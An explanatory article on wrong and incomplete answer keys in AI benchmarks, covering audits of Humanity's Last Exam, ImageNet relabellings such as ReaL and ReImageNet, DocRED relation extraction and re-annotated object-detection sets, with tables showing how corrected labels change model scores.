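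Disputed labels are also more common among the questions that models fail. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures, with ten people's answers to each. Fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer for 19 percent of all the questions, compared with 66 percent of the questions that all six vision-language models in Guo's study failed.

Careful review can remove many of the wrong labels from a benchmark screened for questions that models fail. AdVQA kept questions that fooled models, and Guo expected it to have a larger share of disputed answers than VQA v2. Its share was 10.5 percent, about half that of VQA v2, perhaps because AdVQA also left out questions that annotators judged invalid. The pictures in the released ImageNet-A were selected by hand to show a single object clearly. One annotator who labelled a sample of them blind found that 10 percent of the labels were wrong,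 no more than in ImageNet itself.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is the best-known exam of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in early 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities, and some include images. Nearly a thousand people contributed to it. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

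*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened its questions against AI models and then put them through two rounds of human review. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and any question the models could answer was rejected. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed to answer and that went on to human reviewers.

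If 5 percent of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models never matched one, then 3,500 of the 13,000 survivors, or 27 percent, would have had a wrong answer before a reviewer saw them. Nobody knows the real error rate among the submissions, and the attempts include repeated tries at the same question, so this calculation shows only how much a modest error rate can grow. A writer who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may also stop at a version that is ambiguous.

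The exam therefore depended heavily on its reviewers. In the first round, they rated the questions and helped improve them. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers chose the best. Reviewers were told that a question should be precise and have a single, objectively correct answer, but they did not have to verify the full accuracy of the author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

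The five-minute rule is understandable, since an expert can need hours to check a research-level question thoroughly. But it made the review much better at catching vague or trivial questions than at catching wrong answers. A reviewer with five minutes cannot tell a wrong answer to a clear, difficult question from a right one, and the models' failure to give the wrong answer would have seemed to confirm that the question was hard.

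After the exam's release, its makers invited the public to report errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion* announced a bounty for mistakes that made a question invalid or inaccurate, especially those that are hard to notice. The bounty closed on March 21, 2025.

### How many of its answers are wrong

In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. The team had noticed strange questions while testing its agents. It used those agents and human experts for the audit, and concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicts the answers to 29 percent of the text-only questions in these fields, plus or minus 3.7 points.

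Some of the cases are clear. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only about five atoms of oganesson, nobody has measured its properties, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. The published tables of noble gases on Earth omit it. Another question asked what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the reference answer was nectar. FutureHouse found studies reporting aphids and sometimes pollen in the stomachs of snakeflies and their relatives, but none reporting that snakeflies eat nectar. Somebody may have seen a snakefly eat nectar once, but that would not make nectar the single, objective answer that the instructions required.

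FutureHouse blamed the incentives for the wrong answers. Writers had to find questions that models failed, and reviewers didn't have to confirm the answers. Those rules reward trick questions, including ones that their own writers get wrong.

Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They commissioned a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with the reference answer on about 18 percent of them. The figure rose to 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they noted was close to FutureHouse's. A separate audit gave a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent.

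Most of the gap between 18 and 29 percent therefore comes from the counting rule. When that rule requires only one dissenter, the makers' own figure is just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3 to 32.7 percent.

The two sides interpret the number differently. Phan and colleagues call it disagreement and compare it with medicine, where competent physicians often disagree about complex cases. On that reading, many of the flagged answers are disputed rather than wrong. This is a fair point about some health questions, but it doesn't justify the oganesson answer. Disputed questions are also unsuitable for the exam, because HLE grades every answer as either right or wrong.

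### Checking every question

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models, split each item into the problem, the final answer and the author's explanation, and judged each part separately.

In the first stage, outside experts assessed each part. Several leading models also tried each problem eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then confirmed only the 668 items for which they had positive reason to think that both the problem and the answer were sound.

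In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to items that looked fixable. They could correct an item but not change what it was meant to test. Models supplied further suggestions, and a final group of experts chose or combined the versions, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, because the experts disagreed or because settling them would have required unusual assumptions or knowledge the team lacked.

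More than 27 percent of HLE is usable. The team set a deliberately high bar for confirmation, and about half of the items that missed the first cut still had valid answers. Many of the revisions repaired only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain set also partly reflects who was available to check the items. The second stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and classed items from fields with less clear-cut standards as uncertain. In engineering and the humanities, most of the unconfirmed answers were uncertain and very few were shown to be wrong.

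In mathematics and biology, by contrast, the reviewers could usually reach a verdict, and they judged 37 and 38 percent of the unconfirmed answers invalid, respectively. Among the faults they recorded in the answers of revised items, incorrect answers were by far the most common, at roughly 70 percent in chemistry and 97 percent in biology and medicine. The rest were incomplete answers, vague answers and bad formatting. In computer science, nearly all the faults in the problem statements were broken notation.

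Several of the errors Zhai and colleagues describe are surprisingly basic for an exam at the limits of human knowledge:

- A medical question describes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation. The nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain, which is the corrected answer.
- A computing question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asks how often the larger model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The key said less than always, because of tiny numerical differences between computer chips' routines. In theory the rate is exactly 1.
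- A physics question had a key with a negative value for an energy that can only be positive.

A model that knows its anatomy would have answered "midbrain" and been marked wrong. That is probably how the question got into the exam.

### What the corrections did to scores

Zhai and colleagues evaluated eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, averaging five attempts at each question. Their results table omits one of the models, Qwen3.5-Plus. The second pair of columns covers only items whose problem or answer changed.

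| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
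| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model in the table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the whole set and 30 to 40 points on the changed items. Their order on the whole set stayed the same, apart from the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Those two have identical original scores in both columns, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence, so their relative positions may be unreliable.

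The gaps between models changed more than their ranking did. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking to 1.8 behind. But on the changed items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

The table can also be used to estimate how much of the exam was affected. If the unchanged items contribute nothing to the gain, the changed items' share of the set is the gain on the whole set divided by the gain on the changed items. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26 percent. The share is also 26 percent for four other models, and 24 and 29 percent for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the scored questions had a problem statement or an answer that needed changing. This is similar to the other audits' figures, although some of these changes only repaired the wording.

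From that share, one can also calculate how the models did on the unchanged questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 48 percent of them correctly, GPT-5.2 about 40 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast about 24 percent. All seven models did better on the repaired questions, most of them by a large margin. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, scored 43 percent.

Once the answers were corrected, the questions turned out to be easier than the rest of the exam, as one would expect if the failure screen had let in many fairly ordinary questions because their answers were wrong. Guo found something similar with photographs. A separate group of models scored 22 percent on ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed, and 44 percent on the 444 of those images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. The models still got most of the 444 wrong, so a verified set can remain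 hard.

There are two other possible reasons for the pattern in HLE. The untouched questions include the uncertain ones, some of which presumably still have wrong answers that lower the scores. Models also helped to suggest the repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards the answers models tend to give. Scores differ much less between models on the repaired questions than on the others, with a spread of 9 points against about 24, which would fit either an easier set or a biased one.

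Part of the gain of 30 to 40 points also comes from better questions rather than better answer keys. The models answered the revised problems afresh, so a model may have been right the second time because the revision added a missing condition. Both faulty questions and wrong keys make models look less capable than they are.

Wrong reference answers also raised HLE's calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual success rate. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 70 to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from models being sure of correct answers that the key marked wrong. Over the whole set, GPT-5.2's error fell only from 45 to 36, so the models were still much too confident.

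### The current version

HLE's makers have since moved to HLE-Diamond, a smaller, refined set of 1,000 questions. Phan and colleagues had already announced HLE-Rolling, a version that takes in corrections and new questions over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives HLE-Diamond a tenth of the weight in the company's overall index of model ability. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Models get one attempt at each question, without tools, and another language model grades whether the response is equivalent to the reference answer.

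When Artificial Analysis introduced the current index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about three points either way. Comparing this score with results on the original 2,500 questions doesn't show how much the cleaning affected scores, because the questions changed along with the quality of the answer key.

A model that answers two thirds of such an exam correctly would also be a risky choice for screening questions for the next one. The models that screened HLE in 2024 failed most of its sound questions as well as the bad ones, so questions with wrong reference answers remained a minority. Today's models would screen out far more of the sound questions, and those left might resemble the items left from CIFAR-10 unless experts properly checked each answer before release.

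### Which way the errors push

The screen removed questions on which the screening models matched the key, so at the start those models matched almost none of the key's wrong answers. Wrong answers in the key could therefore unfairly lower these models' scores, but could hardly ever raise them.

Later models can match the wrong answers, and by early 2026 they agreed with the original key on 8 to 20 percent of the items that needed changing. Some of those matches deserved credit, because only the item's wording was wrong. The same models answered 43 to 53 percent of the revised versions correctly, so even if every match had been undeserved, the errors would have lowered their scores far more than they raised them.

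A wrong answer key can give a model points it doesn't deserve. One HLE question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used at once, and an independent expert supported that reading. But a slide deck on the website of California's pharmacy board is easily misread as giving the one-hour limit for both. FutureHouse suspected that the question's author had misread it, and noticed that AI research tools often reach the key's answer by misreading the same slides, so a model that searches the web can earn the point by repeating the mistake.

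This will happen more often as models search more and as HLE's questions and answers circulate online for longer. Audits tend to miss wrong labels that models match, so the 8 to 12 points that Zhai and colleagues found may somewhat overstate the net deflation. For the models they tested, only a great many undetected errors like the ampoule one would cancel that deflation, and no audit of HLE has found more than a few.

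## Images with several correct labels

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) uses one ImageNet photograph to show the problem with scoring against a single label. The photograph has a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground and a picket fence in the background. All five are ImageNet classes, and the stored label is "picket fence". Unlike the oganesson answer in Humanity's Last Exam, this label is correct, but a model that answers "groom" is marked wrong even though that answer is also correct.

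### Why one label per photograph fails

ImageNet labeled the picture as a fence because its builders had found the picture by searching for that class, and the workers who confirmed that a fence was there were told to ignore any other objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* explains that the search query therefore fixed the label before anyone had looked at the picture.

The same study asked people to pick out the main object in ImageNet photographs. Of the 10,000 photographs sampled, 2,156 contained several objects, and in 650 of those most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label. In a typical case, a photograph of a soldier is labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, but people would say it mainly shows a military uniform.

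A picture of a single object can also have several correct labels, because many of ImageNet's classes overlap. Every African elephant with visible tusks is also a "tusker", and nearly every picture of a sports car includes a "car wheel". "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though people now use the words interchangeably. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are also separate classes. "Sunglass" was meant for lenses used to start fires, but its pictures show sunglasses.

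The class "tiger cat" is harder to repair than "notebook", for which a grader can also accept "laptop". Kisel and colleagues found striped house cats, South American wild cats and actual tigers in the "tiger cat" class, so accepting a second label would not fix it. When they ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the training images with this label, it classified 57 percent as tabby cats, 24 percent as tigers and 7 percent as tiger cats.

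Smaller image sets have the problem too. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) describes a CIFAR-100 picture labeled "forest" that also appears to show a man and a boy. It also describes a handwritten digit in MNIST that models rate as 54 percent likely to be a 9 and 46 percent likely to be a 4. The MNIST picture has only one digit, so a second label would reflect doubt about which digit it is rather than the presence of another object.

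### How a correct label can favour some models

A stored label that is correct but incomplete can only lower a score, but it can lower some models' scores more than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, 300 of which have two correct labels, and two models each give a correct label for 90 percent of the photographs in both groups. Each model gets 630 points on the 700 photographs with one correct label and gives 270 correct answers on the other 300. The first model chooses between the two correct labels at random, so it matches the stored label 135 times and scores 76.5 percent. The second has learned which of the two is usually stored, so it matches 243 times and scores 87.3 percent.

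Both scores are below the true score of 90 percent, so neither is inflated. But the second model scores 10.8 points higher even though the two are equally good at recognising objects, so its score is inflated only relative to the first model's.

ImageNet's training labels came from the same kind of search as its validation labels, so a model can learn patterns in the validation labels from the training photographs. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) tested whether models had learned these patterns. They first relabelled the validation set, using predictions from six image models as candidate labels. They kept the old label if all six models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was in the picture. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team discarded the 3,163 images left without a label.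 *ReaL accuracy*, short for "reassessed labels", counts a model's answer as correct if it matches any of the image's new labels.

Beyer and colleagues then calculated the score of an imaginary model that picks at random among each image's correct labels. On images with the old label "desktop computer", it would match that label only 29.9 percent of the time, because most of these images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best real models then available, matched it 71.1 percent of the time.

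*From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports that even on pictures where people chose a different main object from the stored one, models matched the stored label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. Models could also beat random choice by naming the most prominent object, if the label usually describes it, but that can't explain the result on these pictures. The models may have learned, for example, that pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often include uniforms, while pictures labelled "military uniform" seldom include a pickelhaube.

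Because models learned these habits, some later progress looked larger than it was. From AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 19.7 points on the old labels and 20.1 points on the ReaL labels. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, it rose by 12.3 points on the old labels but only 7.6 on the ReaL labels. By then the best models had higher ReaL accuracy than the old labels themselves. Noisy Student reached 90.6 percent, while the old labels, graded as if they were a model's answers, score 90.0 percent.

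### What later relabellings added

Shankar and colleagues used trained reviewers instead of crowd workers. Three members of the team spent three months judging 182,597 different predictions from 72 models on about 40,000 images. Half of the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later set that four members of the team had collected by the same method. The team wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog show judge about the hardest breeds. They found more than one correct label on 18.2 percent of the ImageNet images. When they accepted any correct label, the median model gained 8.9 points.

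Both projects took their candidate labels from existing models, so they could miss objects that only a later model would identify. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) measured how much this mattered. Five expert reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by a stronger model, which scored 96.3 percent on Shankar and colleagues' labels. In 221 cases, none of the earlier models had given the same answer, and the reviewers judged the stronger model correct in 140 of those.

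One of the answers in the review was "taxi", for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found photographs of the same model of taxi there. In the case that gave the paper its title, the model answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298, or 44 percent, were correct, unclear or the fault of the label. The model's score rose to 97.9 percent. The panel checked only answers that the old labels marked wrong, so the review could raise the score but not lower it. The other 378 were real mistakes, and a person who knew the classes would find about 41 percent of them obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

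Incomplete labels can also distort comparisons between test sets. Models score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which many researchers took as a sign that the models cope badly with new pictures. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that much of the drop occurs because more of the newer pictures have several correct labels. When they took as many answers from each of 315 models as the picture had correct labels, the gap shrank substantially. Some of the gap probably remains, since Shankar and colleagues still found a drop of 5 to 8 points when they accepted any correct label, while each of their five human labellers did about equally well on both sets.

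### ReImageNet

ReImageNet (Volkov et al., 2026) is the most thorough relabelling so far. Seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, reviewed all 50,000 validation images. None was a professional expert in the subject matter, but they included geology specialists and dog and car enthusiasts. The team tried to assign people classes they already knew something about.

The annotators worked on groups of related classes, typically about seven at a time, so that they didn't have to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling, they looked through the pictures in each class and wrote down what it contained in practice, which often differed from the official definition. For instance, "ear" officially means a spike of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn on the cob and other forms of corn. The annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels.

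The annotators received suggestions from models throughout. A detector proposed up to five boxes per picture, and OpenCLIP listed its 20 most likely classes with example photographs. The annotators could accept, change or ignore these. When the paper appeared, they were still working on a second pass, checking their work against suggestions from multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text.

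At first the annotators had to label every object they could find. They zoomed in on socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how long each person looked. The team then changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices straight away.

About 12 percent of the old labels are wrong when judged by the new ones. This includes the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. The other 8.3 percent show something from an ImageNet class, but the old label names something else.

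More than one label is correct for 33.3 percent of the images. Earlier relabellings put the share between 11 and about 22 percent. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original rule of labelling everything, so the figure partly depends on how thoroughly the annotators labelled each image.

The table shows how a selection of models scored on the 48,114 images that have at least one correct label.

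| Model | How it learned to classify | Old labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| SigLIP2-g | Matching pictures to text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Comparison with ImageNet's training photographs | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
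| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet's training labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's training labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Supervised models, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 points, while the multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points. EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 18.8 points to 13.7.

The images left out of the table provide some of the clearest evidence that supervised models repeat mistakes in the old labels. Volkov and colleagues also report scores on the old labels for all 50,000 images, so one can calculate the models' results on the 1,886 that show nothing from any class. EVA-02 gave the old label on about 75 percent of them, and GPT-5.4 on about 40 percent. Some matches are expected, because a picture usually looks at least a little like the thing its label names. The annotators may also have rejected some good labels.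 But these explanations apply to both models and don't account for such a large difference.

### How much of the supervised models' lead was real

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier study by the same group (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026), used new labels for 31,250 images from 625 classes. It left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify, but kept the dogs. With the new labels, EVA-02's score barely changed, from 90.13 to 90.04 percent, while that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 76.40 to 82.36 percent. The gap between them narrowed from 13.7 points to 7.7.

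On 1,894 of the images, the only correct label differs from the old one. EVA-02 has the highest overall score of the 13 models with either set of labels, but it was right on only 26.8 percent of these images and ranked twelfth. InternVL3.5, a multimodal language model that ranks eleventh overall on the old labels, came first with 39.0 percent.

Kisel and colleagues also report how often each model was right under both keys. Subtracting this from each of the model's two scores gives the share of images it got right under that key alone.

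| Share of all images | EVA-02 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both keys | 84.4% | 72.8% |
| Right under the old key only | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Right under the new key only | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Wrong under both keys | 4.2% | 14.0% |

EVA-02's score hardly changed, but its result did change on more than 11 percent of the images. The gains and losses happened to cancel.

The old key can credit a model for a wrong answer only if the old label was wrong and the picture shows something from another class, as in 9.5 percent of the images. On those images, EVA-02 matched the wrong old label about 61 percent of the time and gave a correct new one 28 percent of the time. GPT-4o did each about 38 percent of the time. By the formula for wrong labels, e × (m − t), these wrong labels raised EVA-02's score by about 3.1 points and had almost no net effect on GPT-4o's.

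The rest of the change comes from pictures where the old label was correct but incomplete, and from pictures with no correct label, for which the study counted any answer as correct. These two groups added 3.0 points to EVA-02's score under the new key and 6.0 to GPT-4o's.

EVA-02's old score was therefore close to its new one because it had gained about three points by repeating wrong labels and lost about three on the other pictures. GPT-4o also lost points on the other pictures, but it didn't gain any by repeating wrong labels. If the new labels are taken as the standard, EVA-02's old score was inflated by about 6 points relative to GPT-4o's, though not in absolute terms. The old labels don't explain EVA-02's remaining lead of 7.7 points.

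The results for DINOv3, which was trained without labels, also suggest that the advantage comes from ImageNet's labels. A version that compared each picture with the class names scored 4.1 points higher with the new labels. A version that used the labels of the most similar ImageNet training photographs gained only 1.4 points, much like a supervised model. The second version was also a much larger network, which may explain part of the difference.

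Some of the corrections are themselves wrong. For images whose old label was wrong, the team later asked annotators to look again and showed them suggested labels, including GPT-4o's, without naming the sources. Among the images with a single new label, GPT-4o's label differed from the first correction about half the time, and the annotators judged half of those corrections completely wrong. At least a quarter of the 1,894 corrections were therefore wrong, and some of the answers counted against EVA-02 may have been right.

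### Is the new test just easier?

The March study counted every answer as right on the 4.3 percent of images that had no correct label. This favours models with low scores, because they had more points to gain on those images. If EVA-02 and GPT-4o matched the old labels on them about as often as EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 do in ReImageNet, then without these images the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-4o would have fallen from about 12.8 points to 8.0, a reduction of more than a third instead of nearly half.

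In ReImageNet, which leaves such images out, the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 fell by about a quarter. The reduction was substantial in both studies, but its size shouldn't be treated as constant, because the studies also differ in their models, the animals they include and how they turn a language model's reply into a class name.

A more general objection is that accepting any of several labels makes a test easier, because a model can name the object it recognises best instead of guessing which one the key names. If this were the main reason for the higher scores, accuracy should rise with the number of correct labels, but it hardly does. EVA-02 is right on 91.5 percent of the ReImageNet pictures with one correct label, 90.7 percent of those with two and 92.3 percent of those with six or more. GPT-5.4's figures are 77.9, 76.7 and 79.0 percent. Pictures with many labels tend to be crowded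 scenes with small objects, which Volkov and colleagues think cancels the advantage of having more correct answers.

The supervised models also lead by about the same margin on pictures with exactly one correct label, where the new rule is as strict as the old one. On these pictures, EVA-02 is 13.7 points ahead of GPT-5.4, the same as its lead across all pictures.

To get a strict single-label test, Volkov and colleagues cropped images around individual objects. They expanded the box around each object as far as they could without touching another box, and left out boxes that already overlapped. This gave 38,628 crops, each with exactly one labelled object and covering 82 percent of the original picture on average.

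Every model tested did worse on the crops than on whole pictures. EVA-02 fell from 91.4 to 77.8 percent, SigLIP2-g from 89.0 to 78.9, and Gemma 4 from 75.4 to 65.8. EVA-02's lead over Gemma 4 shrank from 16 points to 12, and SigLIP2-g moved slightly ahead of EVA-02. So a strict test produces much lower scores but doesn't restore the supervised models' old advantage.

Testing on crops answers only part of the objection. Cropping removes context and changes the object's size and position, which makes recognition harder whatever the scoring rule. This may lower the scores of supervised models more, because they learned from whole photographs. On tight crops with little background, EVA-02 dropped to 58.0 percent, behind Gemma 4 at 59.7. The team also lacked the computing power to run GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL on the expanded crops, so Gemma 4 is the only multimodal language model in the expanded-crop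 comparison.

In another strict test, models see the whole picture and must name the object that a viewer notices first. Only 323 pictures with several labels had a single obvious answer. Gemma 4 got 82.0 percent of them right, GPT-5.4 79.6, EVA-02 74.3 and Qwen3-VL 67.8. With so few pictures, each figure has a sampling error of about four or five points either way. Still, the results fit the idea that EVA-02 learned in training to name the object in ImageNet's label, even when people would name another.

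A small test on the weasel family avoids several of these problems. An expert had relabelled 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, with one correct label for each, and found that 47 of the old labels were wrong. Nearly all the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, showed domestic ferrets.

Kisel and colleagues report that EVA-02's accuracy on these photographs rose from 73.6 percent with the old labels to 80.5 percent with the expert's labels, while GPT-4o's rose from 64.2 to 84.3 percent, which put it ahead. The set is tiny and these four classes have unusually bad labels, so the reversal is weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole. But GPT-4o gained about 13 percentage points more than EVA-02 on a test that accepted only one answer per picture, so no model benefited from more lenient scoring.

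## Objects, documents and facts that nobody labelled

If a model names one object per photograph, an answer key that leaves out a correct label can lower its score but not raise it. Other tasks require a complete list, such as every car in a street scene, every fact in an article or every useful page for a search. In these tasks a gap in the key can also raise a score, because the model loses no points for missing something that the annotators missed too.

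A hypothetical picture contains 14 objects, but its answer key lists only 10. A detector returns 11 boxes: nine on listed objects, one on an unlisted object and one false alarm.

| | Against the key | Against all 14 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 9 of 11, or 82% | 10 of 11, or 91% |
| Recall | 9 of 10, or 90% | 10 of 14, or 71% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Measured precision is too low because the grader counts the box on the unlisted object as a second false alarm. Measured recall is too high because the detector found 90 percent of the listed objects but only a quarter of the others. This pattern is usual because the objects annotators overlook tend to be small, distant or partly hidden, which also makes them hard for models to detect.

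An incomplete key can raise or lower F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the boxes returned and the objects in the key. Completing the key adds all the unlisted objects to the denominator and twice the number that the model found to the numerator. F1 therefore rises only if the share of unlisted objects that the model found is more than half its measured F1. The detector found 25 percent of them and would have needed more than 43 percent, so the incomplete key inflated its score.

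A second detector finds the same nine listed objects and three of the four unlisted ones, also with one false alarm. Its true F1 is higher than the first detector's, at 0.89 against 0.80. But the grader counts four of its 13 boxes as false alarms, so its measured F1 is lower, at 0.78 against 0.86.

### Facts in Wikipedia articles

DocRED is a benchmark for relation extraction, in which a model reads a Wikipedia article and lists the facts in it, for example that Max Martin produced the song "I Knew You Were Trouble". An average article names about 20 people, places and things. With 96 types of relation between them, there are about 38,000 possible facts, far too many for anyone to check.

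DocRED's annotators therefore saw only about 28 candidate facts per article, most from the database Wikidata and the rest from an early model, and kept 12.5 on average. They never saw true facts that both sources had missed. For instance, the article on the song also names Shellback as a producer, but the key lists only Martin.

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used three stronger models to propose more facts for 4,053 of the articles. Two people checked each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also used logical rules to add facts that follow from others. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling. In the 1,000 articles set aside for evaluation, which went through a second round, the average number of facts per article rose from 12.3 to 34.7, which means the old key had left out almost two thirds of them.

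The effect on scores is clearest for KD-DocRE, a leading model of the time that was trained on the old labels. The scores on the new answer key cover a subset of the same articles.

| KD-DocRE, trained on the old labels | Old key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64.6% | 92.1% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 32.1% |
| F1 | 64.1% | 47.6% |

By these figures, the model returned about 12 facts for a typical article. Eight were in the old key, three were true but unlisted, and one was wrong. It missed about 19 of the 22 unlisted facts. Under the old key, the model lost credit for the three unlisted facts it found but was not penalized for the 19 it missed, so the old key inflated its F1 by more than 16 points.

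Tan and colleagues' main result is that models do around 13 points better on the revised dataset. Those models had also trained on the fuller labels, so the result only seems to point the other way. KD-DocRE's F1 rose to 78.3 percent after retraining, mainly because its recall more than doubled. It had learned from the old training labels to leave out most facts, and the old test labels were too incomplete to show this.

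The new key is probably incomplete too. Annotators still accepted six new facts per article in the second round, so a third round might have found more. Researchers still use both versions, and *Relation as a Prior* (2025) tests language models on each. The same method could get an F1 of 64 on one version and 78 on the other.

### Objects in photographs

Object detection has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four standard benchmarks. Two of them, COCO and Pascal VOC, contain everyday photographs, and the other two, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes for research on self-driving cars.

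The team split the work into small tasks and paid for 5,000 hours of annotation. First, three annotators in turn searched an image for one class of object. Each could see the earlier marks and added any missing instances, including doubtful ones. Two more annotators then drew and checked a tight box around each marked instance. Finally, at least 11 people said what was in the box. The team adjusted their votes for people's tendency to accept a proposed label and stored the result as a soft label. Experts also looked for missed objects and removed duplicates.

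The number of labelled objects rose by 5 percent on Cityscapes, 9 percent on Pascal VOC, 40 percent on COCO and 60 percent on KITTI. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. In COCO's 5,000 validation images, the number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and the number of labelled books from 1,161 to 3,218, because the original annotators had often drawn one box around a whole group or labelled only a few of its members. Some classes lost labels, and the number of labelled televisions in COCO fell by 40 percent, which Penquitt and colleagues attribute to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria.

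Experts then searched a sample of images for objects still missing from the labels. The old labels had missed between 11 and 42 percent of the visible objects, and the new ones between 4 and 12 percent. For COCO, the experts estimated that the old labels had missed 13 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a 40 percent rise in labelled objects. They counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels average 10.3. Much of the rise on COCO may therefore depend on whether labellers count grouped objects, such as books on a shelf, individually.

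Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both the original labels and the new ones, using only new labels with at least 80 percent of the vote. The scores below are average precision, averaged over object classes and over stricter and looser rules for how well a box must fit. The first three detectors are *open-vocabulary* models, which look for whatever a text prompt names. The other three were trained on each benchmark's original labels.

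| Detector | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 80.0 → 73.8 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | 44.5 → 43.8 | 69.6 → 65.4 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 → 28.6 | 52.8 → 49.2 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 9.3 → 9.6 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 → 47.2 | 70.3 → 64.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 |
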